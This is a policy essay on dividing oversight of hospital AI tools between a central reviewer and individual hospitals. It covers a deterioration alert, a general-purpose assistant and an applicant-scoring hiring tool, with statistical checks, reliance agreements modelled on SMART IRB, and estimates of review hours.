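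The centre can gather far more evidence than any hospital. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes another deterioration score, which was built on about 900,000 admissions at seven hospitals and then tested on almost 1.8 million past admissions at 21. The developers were testing their own product, so a central reviewer would still need specialists to inspect the work. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) screened 13,171 references to find 95 studies and then appraised their methods. A 25-bed hospital can't do a review like that, and there is no reason for 300 hospitals to do it separately.

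Pooled records are still more important for checking fairness, because even the teaching hospital would need nearly a year and a half to measure the alert's accuracy in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

But pooled records may contain few patients from small hospitals. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) calls this "rural invisibility" and warns that it makes harm to rural patients harder to detect. To measure the alert's accuracy among patients at small hospitals, the centre would need a year's records from 12 hospitals the size of the rural one, so it has to recruit such hospitals deliberately.

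### What each hospital checks

If the alert catches 75% of cases, a hospital needs about 288 cases to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The teaching hospital can collect them in a silent run of about two months. The rural hospital would need 12 years, so it should look for gross failures and for facts that outsiders would miss. For example, it has no intensive care unit, so it sends its sickest patients elsewhere, and its records may list them as transfers. A test that counts only deaths and moves to intensive care would then treat a correct alert for one of these patients as a false alarm. A nurse could explain this to the centre by phone.

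The rural hospital could also run the alert on last year's records and tell the centre if it flagged 13 or fewer of the 24 patients who deteriorated. An alert that really catches 75% of cases would do this badly by chance about 2% of the time, whereas one that catches only 40% would do so about 95% of the time. With 100 hospitals of this size, the centre should expect about two false reports a year, and could easily check them.

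The right alert threshold depends on who is available to respond. Suppose a low threshold catches 75% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flags 22% of the others, while a high one catches 60% and wrongly flags 12%. Counting one alert per patient, the teaching hospital would get about 27 alerts a day at the low threshold and 16 at the high one, and its response team might be able to handle only 16. The rural hospital would get about four a week at the low threshold and two at the high one, so false alarms would add little work. The low threshold would catch about four more deteriorating patients a year there, and early warning matters a lot if the nearest intensive care unit is two hours away by road. The rural hospital could sensibly choose the low threshold and the teaching hospital the high one.

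Each hospital also has to decide who answers an overnight alert, which the centre can't judge. The hospital should not leave the checking to the department that wanted the alert. The sample table of roles in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) roughly does this, because it makes a tool's "business owner" accountable both for validating the tool and for monitoring its accuracy over time. Banks gave the checking to a separate unit. A small hospital could give it to its quality manager or swap reviewers with a neighbouring hospital.

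Either the hospital or the centre should be able to switch the alert off without asking the other. The hospital will notice first if a laboratory change ruins its scores, and the centre will notice first if a rare fault appears once at each of 16 hospitals. Both should write down in advance what would make them switch it off and what staff will use instead, since nurses who have relied on an alert for two years may have stopped scoring patients by hand.

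### What the published templates cover

Hospital networks have published many templates for governing AI. The Coalition for Health AI released playbooks in eight areas on 27 May 2026 (CHAI, 2026). *AI Governance in Community Health* (CHAI, 2026) lists the accompanying materials, including a questionnaire for new AI tools and sample contract terms from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. The Joint Commission launched its voluntary certificate the following week. The certificate covers how a hospital governs AI and does not validate any product, so a certified hospital could still be using a bad alert (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). For small hospitals, *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (Lin, Uridge and Rowell, 2026) offers a core policy of 19 sections with optional modules for particular uses.

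These documents mainly help a hospital govern itself and bargain with its vendor. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* calls the underlying assumption "flipped responsibility", in which the health system answers for validation instead of the vendor or regulator. Research ethics offers a closer model for a hospital that wants to share validation with a central reviewer. SMART IRB's *Master Common Reciprocal Institutional Review Board Authorization Agreement* (2016) is a standard reliance agreement that an institution signs once and can then use for any study. More than 1,300 institutions have joined.

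### A reliance agreement for the alert

An ethics agreement is between the reviewing board and the relying hospital, but an AI agreement also needs to include the developer, because it has many of the facts and can change the product. The centre should make accepting the terms a condition of its review, so that the developer signs once for all 300 hospitals.

The agreement should give each of the seven questions to one named body, so that neither side can assume the other has dealt with it. SMART IRB's *Institution v. IRB Responsibilities* (2018) assigns the duties of ethics review this way. The hospital's own board must not repeat the review, but it may check the quality of the central board's work and send comments. The same rule would suit oversight of the alert.

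Each month the hospital should tell the centre how many patients the alert scored, how many it flagged and how many deteriorated, along with the software version and the threshold. No patient's record has to leave the hospital. The developer must agree to this reporting in writing, because an ordinary contract could prohibit it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause on confidentiality covers "performance benchmarks", and a cautious hospital lawyer might read that as a ban on sharing accuracy results. The agreement should also let staff report harm confidentially to an independent body, as *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) recommends.

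For updates, the Council's sample contract requires 30 days' notice and a trial in the hospital's test system, and lets the hospital delay or reject a new version. This protects one hospital well, but if 300 hospitals use the clause separately, they will test the same update 300 times and run several versions at once. The developer should send each update to the centre first. The centre would decide whether the update could change patients' scores, and only then would hospitals repeat their own checks. A hospital could put off an update for, say, a year, after which the developer would withdraw the old version everywhere.

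Everyone who reviews the alert should declare any ties to the developer or its competitors. Under SMART IRB's agreement, each hospital normally examines its own researchers' conflicts, and the central board may add stricter conditions. If a hospital has a conflict, another hospital should do its site check.

The deadlines in the Council's sample clauses are a reasonable start. The developer would report critical incidents within two hours, other incidents within 24 hours, and a fall in accuracy beyond an agreed margin within 48 hours. The centre needs deadlines too, perhaps 30 days to decide on an update and one day to pass on a confirmed danger. If it misses the deadline for an update, the old version should stay in use. Treating silence as acceptance, as the EU's rule on trials does when a country doesn't respond, would be risky here because the update would reach patients at every hospital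 at once.

SMART IRB's main terms include no appeal process. A hospital that disagrees with the central board can immediately withdraw the study from the board's review. Withdrawal helps with a bad approval, but not when a hospital thinks the centre wrongly refused a tool, and it doesn't protect the other 299 hospitals from a fault that one has found. So any hospital should be able to send the centre an objection with evidence. The centre would have to answer in writing within 20 working days and show the exchange to every hospital. If five hospitals raised the same objection, reviewers who had not worked on the original decision would reconsider it. This would give the centre some of the benefit of having many local reviewers.

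The agreement also has to specify who pays if the centre's mistake harms a patient. Johns Hopkins, for instance, signs a separate letter on liability with each partner before it uses SMART IRB, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Execution of Reliance Agreements For Studies Subject to Single IRB Review*. SMART IRB's *Implementation Checklist and Documentation Tool* (2025) gives a default and a few alternatives to tick for liability, insurance and the cost of review, which by default the relying hospital does not pay. A similar form would save 300 legal teams from drafting their own terms.

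### Whether a hospital may be stricter or looser

A hospital should be free to use the alert less than the centre allows, whether by refusing it, keeping it to two wards or switching it off. Its patients then get the care they had before, and a mistaken decision affects only that hospital. SMART IRB similarly lets relying hospitals add stricter corrective measures of their own after a problem.

A hospital should ask the centre before going further than the centre has tested, such as by using the alert on children or letting the software call the emergency team without a nurse checking first. It would apply with results from a silent run, and if the centre agreed, every other hospital could use the same variation. Hospitals need the right to make changes without permission to remove an immediate danger, as SMART IRB allows researchers to do in an approved study.

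Neither raising nor lowering the threshold is stricter overall, because a higher one causes fewer false alarms but misses more patients. The centre should therefore set both an upper and a lower limit, based mainly on how many patients the alert misses. Earlier work on warning scores aimed for 10% to 20% of alerts to be right, according to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*. At the rural hospital's low threshold, just under 10% would be right. A national rule that at least 10% of alerts be right would forbid that sensible threshold to spare nurses about two extra alerts a week.

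Hospitals should still report some restrictions to the central authority. If a hospital turns the alert off for dialysis patients because it keeps raising false alarms about them, those patients lose a protection that other patients still have, and the alert may have the same fault at other hospitals.

### Counting the hours

Suppose a full review takes 120 hours. If all 300 hospitals each do one, they spend 36,000 hours. If the centre does one and each hospital spends 15 hours on its site check and 10 on coordination, the total is 120 + 300 × 25 = 7,620 hours, which is 79% less. If each hospital also repeats a share *r* of the central review, the total becomes 7,620 + 36,000*r*.

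| Share of the central review that each hospital repeats | Total hours | Saving against 300 separate reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7,620 | 79% |
| 10% | 11,220 | 69% |
| 25% | 16,620 | 54% |
| 50% | 25,620 | 29% |
| 100% | 43,620 | −21% |

The saving disappears if each hospital repeats about 95 of the 120 hours. The centre's hours affect the total much less. A thorough central review using records from many hospitals might take 2,000 hours instead of 120, and the total would still be 9,500 hours. Each extra hour per hospital adds 300 hours, so the centre should do anything that shortens the hospitals' work, such as filling in most of the site form in advance.

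Updates can use up the saving after the first year. If the developer issues four a year and every hospital spends five hours on each one, the hospitals together spend another 6,000 hours a year. This is the main reason for the centre to sort updates before hospitals see them.

The comparison also assumes, unrealistically, that every hospital would otherwise do a full review. If only 61% did, matching the share of hospitals that tested their predictive models for accuracy, they would spend 21,960 hours and the other 117 hospitals would check nothing. For a hospital like the rural one, the division probably adds 25 hours of work but provides a review it would never have done itself.

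Even 25 hours may be hard to find. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) notes that many rural facilities lack the patients, expertise and money to adapt or maintain outside AI models. In a discussion published by the American Hospital Association (2026), a manager at a small independent hospital in Iowa said its AI oversight was largely part of cybersecurity. Cybersecurity staff can judge whether the alert protects patients' data, but they may need help counting the patients it missed.

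The most likely failure is that hospitals treat the site check as a formality. The centre approves the alert, the rural hospital completes its checklist in 20 minutes, and nobody notices that its patients' vital signs reach the software four hours late. To catch this, the centre could visit 15 randomly chosen hospitals a year and redo their checks with them. The centre may also make a mistake, such as counting warnings that came after doctors had already acted, and then all 300 hospitals would have a poor alert with official approval. The monthly figures from large hospitals are the best protection against such mistakes.

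### An assistant with no fixed list of uses

Now suppose the 300 hospitals buy a general-purpose assistant, an AI system that responds to whatever staff type. Nurses use it to simplify discharge leaflets, doctors use it to summarise records, and eventually someone asks it for a drug dose. Whether the assistant works depends more on the task than on the hospital, and the centre can't list the tasks in advance, so it can't make that judgement.

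The central authority should check what is the same at every hospital, including security, what the developer does with patients' data, how often the assistant invents facts on a standard set of tasks, and whether a new version is worse than the old one. It should also collect reports of harm. The hospital decides which uses to allow, much as a formulary committee can restrict the use of an approved drug for purposes the FDA has not reviewed.

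The hospital first has to find out what staff use the assistant for. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample policy has hospitals re-evaluate an AI tool when its intended use changes. This is practical for the alert, but an assistant's use can change with the next question. Suppose staff at the teaching hospital type 30,000 requests a day and a reviewer reads a random 200 a week. A use that makes up one request in 1,000 would take five or six weeks on average to appear in the sample, and by then staff would have made more than 1,100 such requests. Software that sorts every request by topic would find it sooner, but the hospital would have to tell staff that it reads their requests.

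When a use keeps appearing, the hospital should name it, assign it an owner, run a small test of that use and report it to the centre. Once 20 hospitals have reported the same use, the centre could test it for everyone. The centre would then build its list from what staff do. CHAI already organises some work by use, with groups on note summaries and health chatbots, according to a CHAI presentation from January 2026.

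The assistant would take the teaching hospital much more work to oversee than the alert, and the rural hospital could not manage all the work it would require. The rural hospital could allow only uses that the centre has tested, but then some staff would probably turn to chatbots on their own phones, where nobody can see the requests. Staff may also take the centre's approval of the assistant's security as approval of every answer it gives. If the hospital instead left the checking to each doctor, as the VA's leaders did, it would miss errors that recur.

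### A hiring tool

The third product scores applicants for nursing assistant jobs, and the same 300 hospitals use it to decide whom to interview. The questions look much the same, but the hospital is now a poor judge of most of them, because answering yes saves its recruiters time and wrong scores mainly harm the applicants.

Using one tool everywhere also makes its errors more harmful. Suppose the tool wrongly scores 10% of good applicants below the cut-off. If five hospitals each used a different tool with that error rate, and the tools' errors were independent, a good applicant who applied to all five would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all five use the same tool and it gives the same score each time, the chance is 1 in 10. A fault in a drug or an alert harms more people when it reaches every site, but a fault in a hiring tool can also shut the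 same person out of a whole local job market.

More of the decisions should therefore move away from the site. The centre would judge whether the tool picks good workers and is fair, and whether the evidence is sound, as it did for the alert. It would also assign an outside auditor, paid from a common fund, to check the tool at each hospital. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines such an assessor as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, and includes a template for the assessor's report. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample policy is weaker on this point because it has department leaders approve AI for employment purposes, and they are usually the people who want to hire faster.

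The hospital would still describe the job, choose a cut-off score within the centre's limits and name a person to reconsider rejections. It would also interview a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants, without telling the interviewers the applicants' scores, so that the auditor could see whom the tool wrongly rejects. The hospital could stop using the tool at any time but could not loosen any condition. Applicants would need a right of appeal to the centre, because the hospital's right to stop using the tool does not protect them.

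This version relies more on the centre, so a bad central decision would do more damage than in the other two cases. A test of average fairness across 300 hospitals could miss a town where most applicants belong to one small group. A developer that depends on a single approval also has a strong reason to influence the approvers. Hospitals might still avoid oversight entirely by declaring that recruiters only "consider" the score, as employers in New York may have done, so the rule should cover any tool that scores applicants.
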